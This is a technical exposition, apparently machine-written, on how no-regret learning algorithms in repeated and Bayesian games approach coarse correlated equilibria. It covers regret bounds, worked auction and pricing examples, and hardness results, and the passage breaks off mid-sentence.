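# Coarse correlated equilibrium from no-regret learners as a substitute for Bayes-Nash assumptions

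## Bayesian games, regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over all players' joint actions in which no player could raise their expected payoff by switching to a single fixed action. Economists and computer scientists use it to predict what happens when learning algorithms play the same game repeatedly. The standard example is online advertising, where platforms run huge numbers of small auctions. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms to make their decisions.

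Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the older tool for such markets, assumes that each participant knows the probabilities of everything the others might privately know and works out a best response. Coarse correlated equilibrium, the newer tool, requires an assumption only about each participant's regret, which is a property of that participant's own track record.

### Types and the common prior

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs that depend on what all the players do. Players often have private information. For example, a bidder knows what an item is worth to it, and a firm knows its own costs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, represented all of a player's private information with one variable, the player's type. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and each is unsure of the other's costs and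 finances and of how much the other knows about its own.

Harsanyi wanted to get around an infinite regress. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. His solution was to assume that a lottery draws all the types at once, that every player knows the lottery's odds, called the common prior, and that each player then sees only its own type. Every layer of belief follows from this one distribution by conditional probability, so nobody has to write the layers down separately. The assumption is strong and has many critics, and Harsanyi himself went on to treat players whose beliefs fit no single prior.

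A player's type can include which actions it can take, as well as its values and costs. Harsanyi counted uncertainty about a player's available strategies among the three basic sources of incomplete information, and he represented it in the payoffs by assigning an extremely low payoff to any action the player can't take. The most important type below is availability, which determines the markets or channels an agent can use in a given round.

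With types in place, a strategy is a map from types to actions: a complete plan that says what the player would do for each type it might turn out to have. Write $\theta_i$ for player $i$'s type, $s_i(\theta_i)$ for the action its strategy picks, and $u_i$ for its payoff; the subscript $-i$ stands for everybody else. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

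$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(\theta_i),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a_i',s_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big].$$

The prior enters through the expectation, which runs over the types of the other players.

Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work through the simplest interesting case. Two bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. Their values are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and both bidders know this. Suppose the rival always bids half its value. Then a bid of $b$ (up to 1/2) wins whenever the rival's value is below $2b$, which happens with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore expects to earn $(v-b)\cdot 2b$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. Since each bidder's best reply to a rival who bids half its value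 is to do the same, this pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. For example, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and expects to earn 0.32, whereas it would expect to earn 0.30 by bidding either 0.3 or 0.5.

The answer looks like a rule of thumb, but it leans on the prior quite heavily. Let the second bidder's value range uniformly from 0 to 2 instead. Vickrey solved this case in 1961, and the equilibrium bids are

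$$s_1(v_1)=\frac{4}{3v_1}\Big(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{3}{4}v_1^2}\Big),\qquad s_2(v_2)=\frac{4}{3v_2}\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{3}{4}v_2^2}-1\Big).$$

A first bidder with value 0.9, who would have bid 0.45 against a rival with the same value distribution, now bids about 0.55. A second bidder with value 1 bids about 0.43 and loses, although it values the item more. The only change for the first bidder is what it knows about its rival's distribution. These cases are easier to solve than most, since Roughgarden and his co-authors note that the equilibrium with unequal bidders generally has no closed form.

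### Regret

Now take a bidder about whom we know much less. It bids in the same kind of auction round after round, and all we have is the log: its own bids, the rival's bids and the payoffs. We can at least go back over the log and check whether some single bid, repeated every time, would have done better. The average shortfall per round is the bidder's regret. Over $T$ rounds, with $a_i^t$ for player $i$'s action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ for the actions of the others,

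$$\text{Regret}_T=\frac{1}{T}\Big[\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 in each of four rounds and can bid only in tenths. The rival bids 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.25, and the bidder bids 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The bidder wins the first and last rounds and earns 0.8 in total. A constant bid of 0.4 would have won three rounds and earned 1.2, more than any other constant bid. The regret is (1.2 − 0.8)/4, or 0.1 per round.

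The regret calculation holds the rival's bids fixed as logged, so it ignores how the rival might have reacted to different bids. Regret can also be negative, because the benchmark is a constant action, which an agent that adapts well can beat.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret goes to zero (or below) as the rounds accumulate, whatever the other players do. Hartline's review gives a short argument that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this. An opponent who knows the algorithm can compute its next action in every round, and arrange for that action to have a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. The algorithm then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. So a no-regret learner has to randomise. Exponential weights is a no-regret learner that plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially in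 the total payoff that action would have earned so far. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, its expected regret per round after $T$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. For ten possible prices, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ten thousand rounds, this bound is about 0.03.

The statistician James Hannan proved the first result of this kind in 1957, using strategies that played a smoothed best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Hardly anybody noticed it, partly because his writing and notation were cryptic, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. They write that computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered it in the 1990s.

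The definition of no regret does not involve a prior. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) remark in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* that a player can reach no regret without knowing the distribution of the others' values, given only its own payoff after each round.

### Three equilibria, each inside the next

We need equilibrium concepts that allow players' actions to be correlated to describe where such learners end up. Suppose for now that types are fixed, so payoffs depend only on actions, and let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over action profiles, each with one action per player.

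In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so the distribution $\sigma$ is a product of separate distributions, one per player. No player can gain by changing its own action.

Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops the independence. Picture a mediator who draws a profile from $\sigma$ and tells each player, privately, only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always a best reply for a player who has heard its recommendation. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

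$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

The coarse version moves the decision earlier. Each player has to choose between going along with the mediator, sight unseen, and committing to one action of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if going along is at least as good, so that for every $i$ and every $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

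Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied a class of correlation schemes that includes coarse correlated equilibrium. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, the concept resurfaced as the "Hannan set" in work on no-regret dynamics before the term "coarse" first appeared in a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the draws are independent, so a recommendation gives a player no information about the others' actions. Every action the player uses with positive probability is a best reply, so obeying is optimal. For the second inclusion, summing one player's correlated-equilibrium inequalities for a fixed alternative $a_i'$ over all recommendations $a_i$ gives the coarse inequality.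 The converse fails because a sum can be non-negative while one of its terms is negative. Obeying may be at least as good on average as always playing $a_i'$, even if the player would gain by switching to $a_i'$ after a particular recommendation. This requires the player to have at least three actions. With two, the term where the recommendation equals $a_i'$ is zero, and the remaining term is the correlated-equilibrium condition.

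Hartline's review distinguishes the three using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −6 for each player in a tie.

| Joint distribution | Payoff from going along | Best fixed action instead | After hearing "paper": obey, or best switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mix evenly and independently | −2 | −2 | −2, or −2 |
| Even odds on the six pairs without a tie | 0 | −2 | 0, or −5/2 |
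| Even odds on (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) | 0 | 0 (rock) | −1, or 1 (rock) |

The first line is the only Nash equilibrium, and the players tie a third of the time. The second is a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "paper" knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal odds, and any switch risks a tie. The third is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "paper" knows that the other has scissors and could win by playing rock instead. It is still a CCE, because a player who must commit to an action before hearing its recommendation gets 0 from rock, −7/2 from paper and −5/2 from scissors, none of which beats the 0 it gets by following the recommendation.

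None of this requires a mediator. If the two players alternate between the two outcomes on the third line, each has zero regret in the long run, yet each could raise its average payoff by 1 by playing rock whenever it was going to play paper. Swap regret, a stricter measure, counts such conditional improvements, which ordinary regret doesn't include. The second line can also arise without a mediator. If the players start from (rock, scissors) and take turns switching to the best reply, they cycle forever through all six pairs that aren't ties. The correlation comes from the shared history. This link between histories and distributions makes average play among no-regret learners approach the set of CCEs.

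The gap hardly matters in two-player zero-sum games. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that the players' separate action frequencies in any CCE of such a game form a Nash equilibrium. If no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching to a fixed action, those frequencies form a $2\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Hartline's review says that the three sets of equilibria are equal, which isn't quite right. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where ties pay 0, playing each of the three tied pairs with equal probability is a CCE with the Nash frequencies, but a player told "rock" would switch to paper. The result is of limited use for markets, which are not zero-sum between the traders (two bidders both do better when both bid low).

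Outside that class the coarse condition can leave a lot of room. Forges and Ray reproduce a game from Moulin and Vial's work that makes the point well, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom for the row player, and Left strictly dominates Centre for the column player. Eliminating the dominated actions leaves only (Top, Left), which gives each player 3 and is the only correlated equilibrium. Playing the three diagonal cells with equal probability gives each player 4, and the best either can get by committing to a fixed action is 8/3, so this distribution is a CCE. It gives both players more than the correlated equilibrium does, even though each plays a dominated action a third of the time. Exponential weights wouldn't settle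 there, because a dominated action falls steadily further behind in total payoff and its probability shrinks to zero. But the no-regret property alone doesn't exclude it. An analyst who gives up the common prior and assumes only no regret gets a weaker prediction, possibly a much weaker one.

### An agent, two markets

Once types change from round to round, "one fixed action" becomes ambiguous, because an agent could compare itself with the best fixed action for each type or with a single action held across all types. A small example shows the harder comparison.

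An agent values one unit of a good at 1 and a second unit at nothing. Two markets sell the good at the same posted price $p$, between 0 and 1. In each round, each market is open with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Both are therefore open with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. An order is filled at price $p$ if the market is open; otherwise it is not filled and costs nothing. The agent's type in a round is its availability, meaning the set of markets open to it.

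An agent that sees its type before acting places one order in an open market, if there is one. An oblivious agent must order before it knows which markets are open, so it has four actions: no order, an order in the first market, an order in the second, or an order in both. If it places a single order, it may choose a closed market when the other is open. If it orders in both, both orders may go through, and the agent then pays $2p$ for goods worth 1.

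This is a simplified case of the model in *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (Hoefer, Kesselheim and Kodric, 2015). Their bidders face many simultaneous auctions, and each bidder runs one no-regret algorithm over all rounds, updating it with every round's payoff, whichever auctions were open. Their motivating examples are online markets with limited supply and wireless devices whose channels are not always available. Part of the appeal is that the oblivious agent needs only one plan. With $m$ markets there are $2^m$ possible sets of open markets, so an agent with a separate plan for each set would need more than a million plans for twenty markets.

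Harsanyi's players know their own types. The oblivious agent doesn't know its type when it acts, and it needs no belief about how often the markets open or what other agents want. An outside analyst assumes only that the agent's regret against its fixed actions goes to zero. The question is what the analyst can conclude about such agents, and the markets they trade in, without specifying what they believe.

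## Why independent no-regret play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium

When types never change and every agent's regret is small, the empirical distribution of their joint play satisfies the inequalities that define a coarse correlated equilibrium, up to an error no larger than the largest regret. The number of rounds this takes depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agents see after each round.

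### Exponential weights, round by round

Exponential weights tracks the total payoff $U_a$ that the agent would have earned by playing action $a$ in every round so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and $h$, action $a$ gets the weight $(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}$, where $\epsilon$ is a learning rate that the designer picks. The agent plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it looks up what every action would have earned, including the ones it didn't play, and updates the totals.

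With $\epsilon=1$ and payoffs of 0 or 1, a weight doubles whenever its action would have paid. Hartline runs this case for four rounds with two actions:

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Payoffs of the two actions | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

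The expected payoffs add up to 1.7. Playing either action throughout would have earned 2, so the expected regret is 0.3 over four rounds, or 0.075 per round. The worst round is the third, when the algorithm had put four-fifths of its probability on an action that had just stopped yielding a payoff. A lower learning rate would have kept the probabilities closer to even and lost less in that round, but it would also be slower to move towards an action that is consistently better.

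The regret bound comes from tracking the sum of the weights, which starts at $k$ when there are $k$ actions. If action $a$ would have earned $u_a$ in a round, its weight grows by the factor $(1+\epsilon)^{u_a/h}$. Since $u_a/h$ is between 0 and 1, this is at most $1+\epsilon u_a/h$. The agent's probabilities are proportional to the weights, so the sum grows by a factor of at most $1+\epsilon p_t/h\le e^{\epsilon p_t/h}$, where $p_t$ is the agent's own expected payoff in round $t$. Let ALG be the total of these expected payoffs and OPT the total of the best fixed action. After $T$ rounds the sum is at most $k\,e^{\epsilon\,\mathrm{ALG}/h}$. It is also at least the weight of the best single action, $(1+\epsilon)^{\mathrm{OPT}/h}$. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1+\epsilon)\ge\epsilon-\epsilon^2$, gives

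$$\mathrm{ALG}\;\ge\;(1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT}-\frac{h}{\epsilon}\ln k.$$

OPT is at most $hT$, so the agent falls short of OPT by at most $\epsilon hT+(h/\epsilon)\ln k$. Choosing $\epsilon=\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ makes the two terms equal, and dividing by $T$ gives the bound already quoted, $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ per round.

The bound holds however the payoffs are generated, even if rivals determine them while also learning and reacting to the agent's past moves. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.05 after about 3,700 rounds. A hundred actions would require about twice as many rounds, because the number required grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of actions.

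### Learning from one's own payoff

A bidder often finds out only whether it won and what it paid, so it can't update the totals for bids it didn't make. Exp3, a version of exponential weights for this situation, updates the totals with estimated payoffs instead. Suppose the bidder had probability 1/5 of making a particular bid, made it and earned 0.6. Exp3 credits that bid with 0.6 divided by 1/5, which is 3, and credits every other bid with zero. The bid gets this credit one time in five, so its average credit is 0.6, the same as its actual payoff.

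The estimates are noisy, though, and an action the agent rarely plays can get a very large credit. To limit this, the algorithm picks an action uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, so that no action's probability gets too close to zero.

Hartline's short proof for this scheme gives a regret per round of at most $3h\sqrt[3]{(k\ln k)/T}$. A 2002 analysis by Auer and colleagues accounts better for the variance of the estimates and improves the bound to $2.63h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$. For ten actions and a regret of 0.05, the first bound requires about 5 million rounds and the second about 64,000. In a market with one auction a minute, 64,000 rounds take a little over six weeks, while the 3,700 rounds with full feedback take two and a half days. These bounds hold even against the worst possible opponents, and learning may be much faster in calmer conditions.

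The extra factor of $k$ outside the logarithm matters most for agents that bid in many markets at once. With ten possible bids in each of twenty markets, there are $10^{20}$ combined actions. If total payoffs still lie between 0 and 1, the full-feedback bound requires about 74,000 rounds, while the own-payoff bound requires more than $10^{25}$. Even with full feedback, nobody could store a running total for every combined action, so a practical learner has to exploit how its payoff divides among the markets.

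### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose some players, each with its own algorithm, have played $T$ rounds. Write each round's joint action on a card, shuffle the cards and draw one. Let $\sigma_T$ be the distribution of the draw. Player $i$'s expected payoff under $\sigma_T$ is simply its average payoff over the log. If the player ignores its own part of the card and plays $a_i'$ against the others' part, its expected payoff is what $a_i'$ would have averaged over the log. So for every player and every fixed action,

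$$\sum_a\sigma_T(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a^t)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i}^t)\big]\;\ge\;-\text{Regret}_{i}.$$

The left side is the quantity in the definition of a CCE. If nobody's regret exceeds $\epsilon$, no player could gain more than $\epsilon$ by leaving $\sigma_T$ for a fixed action, so $\sigma_T$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE. As the regrets go to zero, $\sigma_T$ gets arbitrarily close to the set of exact CCEs. Otherwise, some sequence of records would stay a fixed distance from the set while converging to a distribution that satisfies all the exact inequalities. That distribution would belong to the set, which is a contradiction.

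The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) averages the players' probabilities in each round instead of the actions they played, and gets the same result with $\epsilon$ equal to the expected regret per round. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) call the theorem folklore in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*.

Each inequality involves only one player's regret, so the players can use different algorithms and need not know one another's payoffs or even how many others there are. If one player behaves erratically, its own inequality may fail, but the others' still hold. The players randomise independently within each round, so any correlation in $\sigma_T$ comes from their shared history.

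For example, agents with ten actions each and full feedback reach a 0.05-approximate CCE, in expectation, after about 3,700 rounds, regardless of the number of agents. In a two-player zero-sum game, their separate action frequencies then form a 0.1-approximate Nash equilibrium, by MacQueen's result. Convergence can be faster when all the players learn in a suitable way, because their payoffs then change gradually and the algorithms can partly predict them. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues cite a version of exponential weights with such a prediction step, whose gap shrinks almost as fast as $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the ordinary algorithm.

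### The average approaches equilibrium while play keeps moving

The theorem applies to the whole record of play, $\sigma_T$, and doesn't guarantee that the agents' behavior settles down. Often it can't. If every player's probabilities converged, then in late rounds each player would draw actions independently from a fixed distribution, and $\sigma_T$ would approach a distribution without correlation. A CCE without correlation is a Nash equilibrium, so learners whose record approaches any other kind of CCE must keep changing their probabilities.

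Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues have an example in which this is good for everybody:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly and the column player uses probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their payoffs add up to about 0.58, because they often land on a cell where neither earns anything. But if the players start at (Top, Left) and take turns switching to their best replies, they cycle through the six cells in which one of them earns 1. Two gradient-based learners played the game for 1,000 rounds. Each of those six cells had between 16% and 18% of the weight in the record of play, and the payoffs added up to 0.98. The row player earned 0.48, compared with 0.33 for its best fixed action, and the column player earned 0.50, compared with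 0.34. Both regrets were negative after about 60 rounds, so the record was an exact CCE rather than an approximate one.

Even the average may fail to settle on a single distribution. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) study a three-by-three game due to Lloyd Shapley, whose only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing evenly. They show that, for a broad class of no-regret learners, the players' long-run frequencies either converge to that equilibrium or approach a hexagon around which they can keep moving. In that case, each circuit takes longer than the one before, because a new round changes the average less as the record grows. The average approaches the set of CCEs but no single member of it, so an analyst's estimate of the frequencies would depend on when the data ended.

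Play can also be chaotic even when its average frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct games with six agents and two actions each where this happens. The agents follow the continuous-time version of exponential weights, and regret falls at the fast rate of $1/T$. The construction needs a perfectly symmetric start. In simulations, a tiny asymmetry sent the agents into one of several different cycles, depending on the details of the disturbance. This is acceptable for estimating a market's average revenue over a year, but the theorem does not help predict the price on a particular day.

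### How little the inequalities exclude

In a game with two players and ten actions each, there are 100 joint actions. A CCE has to satisfy only twenty inequalities, one for each player and fixed action, while a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy 180. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe the set of CCEs as typically large and give an example of one in which none of the players' behavior is sensible.

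Two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't. Each letter also has a penalised version, A⁻ or B⁻, which matches in the same way but lowers its user's payoff by $\epsilon$, so A strictly dominates A⁻ and B strictly dominates B⁻. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both play A⁻ or both play B⁻. Each player earns $1-\epsilon$, while a player who committed to A would match only half the time and earn 1/2. So for any penalty up to 1/2 this is a CCE, even though it consists entirely of strictly dominated actions. With a penalty of 0.4, for example, each player gets 0.6 but could get 1 by playing the unpenalised version of the same letter. The CCE condition allows this because it only compares following the coin with playing a fixed action, and a player who fixes its action also loses the coordination, which is worth more than the penalty.

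Piliouras and colleagues find the same thing in a congestion game, the standard model of shared roads and networks. Two drivers choose between two roads, and using a road costs each driver as much as the number of cars on it. Either driver can also pay a toll of $\epsilon$ that gains them nothing. If they alternate between the roads, never share one, and always pay the toll, each trip costs $1+\epsilon$. Sticking to one road without the toll would cost 1.5 on average. Piliouras and colleagues also prove that some no-regret algorithms converge to this outcome at the rate $1/T$ while playing a dominated action in every round. Such an algorithm can follow the alternating script as long as its costs match the script, and switch to exponential weights if they stop matching.

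Nobody would deploy such an algorithm, and many ordinary learners do stop playing dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove this for a class that includes regret matching, in which the agent plays each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having played that action. Whenever some actions have positive regret, learners in this class play only those actions. If the largest regret is $\epsilon$, any such action earns within $\epsilon$ of the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. A strictly dominated action falls short of the best reply by a fixed margin, so the agent stops playing it once the largest regret is below that margin.

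*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) has a related result for "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is well below that of the best action. If two such learners converge to a distribution, that distribution is a CCE in which neither uses an action that is weakly dominated given the actions the other uses. An analyst who knows which algorithm the agents run can therefore rule out many more outcomes than one who knows only that their regret vanishes.

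### Whether learners can find the good equilibria

A game can have many CCEs, and some may be far better for the players than others. No-regret learning doesn't select for the better ones, because each learner responds only to its own payoff. Could better-designed algorithms steer play toward them?

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, study games with many players whose payoffs are described by a short set of rules, because a full payoff table would be too large. Thirty bidders with ten bids each, for example, have $10^{30}$ joint actions. They show that in such games it is NP-hard to find a CCE with higher total welfare than the worst CCE. No fast algorithm can do this in every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

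The construction starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action has a total welfare of at least $W$. It changes the payoffs so that the $n$ players share the welfare equally, and gives each player an extra action, opting out. A player who opts out alone gets $W/n$. If several opt out, each gets $e/n$, where $W/n \le e < W$. Players who stay in while anyone else opts out get nothing.

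Everybody opting out is an equilibrium with welfare $e$. No CCE is worse, since any player can secure $e/n$ by always opting out. A better CCE must sometimes have everybody staying in, because welfare never exceeds $e$ otherwise. In that CCE, no player can gain on average by switching to always opting out. The switch can't lower a player's payoff when somebody else has opted out, so it can't raise their average payoff when everybody stays in. The average welfare when everybody stays in is therefore at least $W$, so at least one of those joint actions reaches $W$, and finding a better CCE would answer the original hard question.

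Independent learners that run fast algorithms for a manageable number of rounds also compute an approximate CCE quickly. Barman and Ligett extend the hardness result to approximate equilibria, so no such learners can be guaranteed to beat the worst CCE in every game. They may still do better than the worst CCE in a typical market. Barman and Ligett also give an efficient algorithm for finding nearly optimal correlated equilibria in games where each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everybody's actions, as in many models of price and quantity competition. But the algorithm needs a central planner who knows the whole game, and firms that learn separately don't have one.

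In two-player games, linear programming finds the best CCE quickly, but *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) shows that no-regret learners can still have trouble reaching it. The players randomise independently in each round, so $T$ rounds of play produce an average of $T$ uncorrelated distributions. When $T = 1$, a CCE of this form is a Nash equilibrium, and finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. With $n$ actions per player, $n$ rounds are enough to represent any distribution. The paper proves that the problem stays NP-hard for $T$ almost as large as $n$, so computationally efficient learners need roughly $n$ rounds to be sure of a nearly optimal CCE, unless P = NP.

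This is no obstacle for a seller choosing among ten prices, since the regret bounds already require thousands of rounds. It becomes one when an action is a combination of bids across many markets and $n$ is extremely large. The result also applies only to very precise approximations, with errors that shrink as $n$ grows. For cruder approximations, the paper has a weaker result that depends on a conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a random network.

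### What gradient ascent adds

Gradient ascent is the other standard no-regret learner. After each round, the agent moves its probabilities a small step in the direction of the payoffs, then takes the nearest valid set of probabilities. With two equally likely actions, payoffs of 1 and 0, and a step size of 0.2, the numbers become 0.7 and 0.5, and the nearest pair that sums to one is 0.6 and 0.4.

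Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, show that agents who learn in this way satisfy more than the coarse conditions. In the long run they also have no regret for not having followed either of two kinds of rule:

1. Pick a group of actions. Whenever the agent was going to play one of them, it plays a random action from outside the group instead.
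2. Arrange some actions in a ring. Whenever the agent was going to play one of them, it plays one of the two neighbours, with equal odds.

A distribution is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if no player would leave it to follow any such rule. The coarse condition is the special case of the first rule in which the group contains every action but one. When the ring has two actions, the second rule swaps them.

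Allowing players to deviate by exchanging two actions rules out some bad CCEs. In the rock-paper-scissors game with costly ties, alternating between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) is a CCE. It is not semicoarse, because a player who exchanged rock and paper would win every round and raise its average payoff from 0 to 1. The coin toss between A⁻ and B⁻ is not semicoarse either, because a player gains by exchanging A⁻ with A.

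Piliouras and colleagues prove that dominated actions can still survive. An exchange replaces each of two actions with the other, so if an agent plays a dominated action 10% of the time and the better action that dominates it 30% of the time, exchanging them makes it play the dominated one more often. Playing the better action lets the dominated one survive because, with three or more actions, no permitted rule replaces the dominated action with the better one and changes nothing else.

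In some markets, the extra conditions leave only Nash equilibria. Ahunbay and Bichler study firms that post prices on a grid, where the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market and firms that tie split it. Suppose at least two firms share the lowest cost and profit is strictly concave in price. Then every outcome that occurs with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which at least two of the lowest-cost firms charge their cost or one grid step more. If profit is only weakly concave, as in a first-price auction, the same holds with three such firms. With two, the result depends on how the grid is spaced, which is a little uncomfortable because the spacing of permitted bids is often an arbitrary software choice.

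Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* that gradient descent (the same algorithm, applied to losses) satisfies these conditions against any opponents, with a regret per round that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Like ordinary regret, this stronger kind is a property of one agent's own record, and the agents don't have to use the same step size. The pricing result still needs every firm to use gradient ascent, to see after each round what all its other prices would have earned, and to have a cost that never changes.

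## Three ways to learn when types change every round

A learner whose type changes every round can run a separate algorithm for each type, run one algorithm that chooses among strategies that assign an action to every type, or run one algorithm on all rounds and ignore the type. Each approach measures regret against a different set of fixed alternatives, so average play approaches a different kind of equilibrium. The number of rounds required also differs, by a factor of about a thousand in a modest-sized market.

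### One learner for each type

Hartline and colleagues turn a Bayesian game into an ordinary one by splitting up each player. A bidder with three possible values becomes a population of three bidders, each with one fixed value. In every round, all of them pick an action. A lottery then selects one member of each population, and only the selected members play and collect a payoff. Each member's type never changes, so each member can run an ordinary no-regret learner on the rounds when the lottery selects it. In software, this is a single bidder that keeps one algorithm per value and runs the one that matches its value in the current round.

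A round now has two parts: a strategy profile $s$, which lists the action that every member picked, and a type profile $\theta$, which the lottery draws. A distribution $\sigma$ over strategy profiles is a Bayesian CCE if, for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_i(s(\theta);\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_i(a_i',s_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big].$$

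If $\sigma$ puts all its weight on one strategy profile, the inequality is the Bayes-Nash condition. In general, $\sigma$ can correlate the players' strategies, just as an ordinary CCE correlates their actions. The prior still appears in the inequality, but only the analyst uses it.

Hartline and colleagues prove that if every learner's regret vanishes, average play approaches the set of Bayesian CCEs with probability one. The proof groups the rounds in the log by strategy profile. Types are drawn independently of the strategies the players have picked, so the types in each group are a fresh sample from the prior. Their frequencies approach the prior if the group keeps growing, and if it stops growing, its share of the log shrinks to zero. In the limit, the log therefore looks like a strategy profile drawn from some $\sigma$ and a type profile drawn independently from the prior. Each type's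 vanishing regret then gives that type's inequality in the definition of a Bayesian CCE.

This separation fails if types follow a pattern that players can learn. Suppose a rival's type alternates, so that it prefers market A on odd days and market B on even days. A buyer earns 1 in the market the rival isn't using, 0 in the other one, and 0.75 at an outside shop. A buyer whose algorithm learns the pattern earns 1 every day and has no regret. But the definition of a Bayesian CCE pairs the buyer's choices with a random draw of the rival's type. The buyer's expected payoff is then only 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would earn at the shop, so the strategies in the log don't form a Bayesian CCE. Drawing the types once and keeping them fixed doesn't solve the problem. As Hoefer and colleagues point out, bidders could then communicate their types while they learn, which defeats the purpose of a model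 of private information.

Such learners also can't produce some kinds of correlation. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, gives an example with two players who have two types and two actions each. They play matching actions except when both have their second type, when they play opposite ones. A mediator who knew both types could arrange this, but players who pick their strategies before the draw can't, because any pair of strategies that matches for the other three type combinations also matches when both have their second type. Hartline and colleagues exclude such distributions from their definition, and their welfare guarantee depends on the exclusion.

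They also give a bound for finite time. Once each learner's regret is small, average welfare is within about $\delta$ of its long-run guarantee, with probability $1-\rho$, after at most

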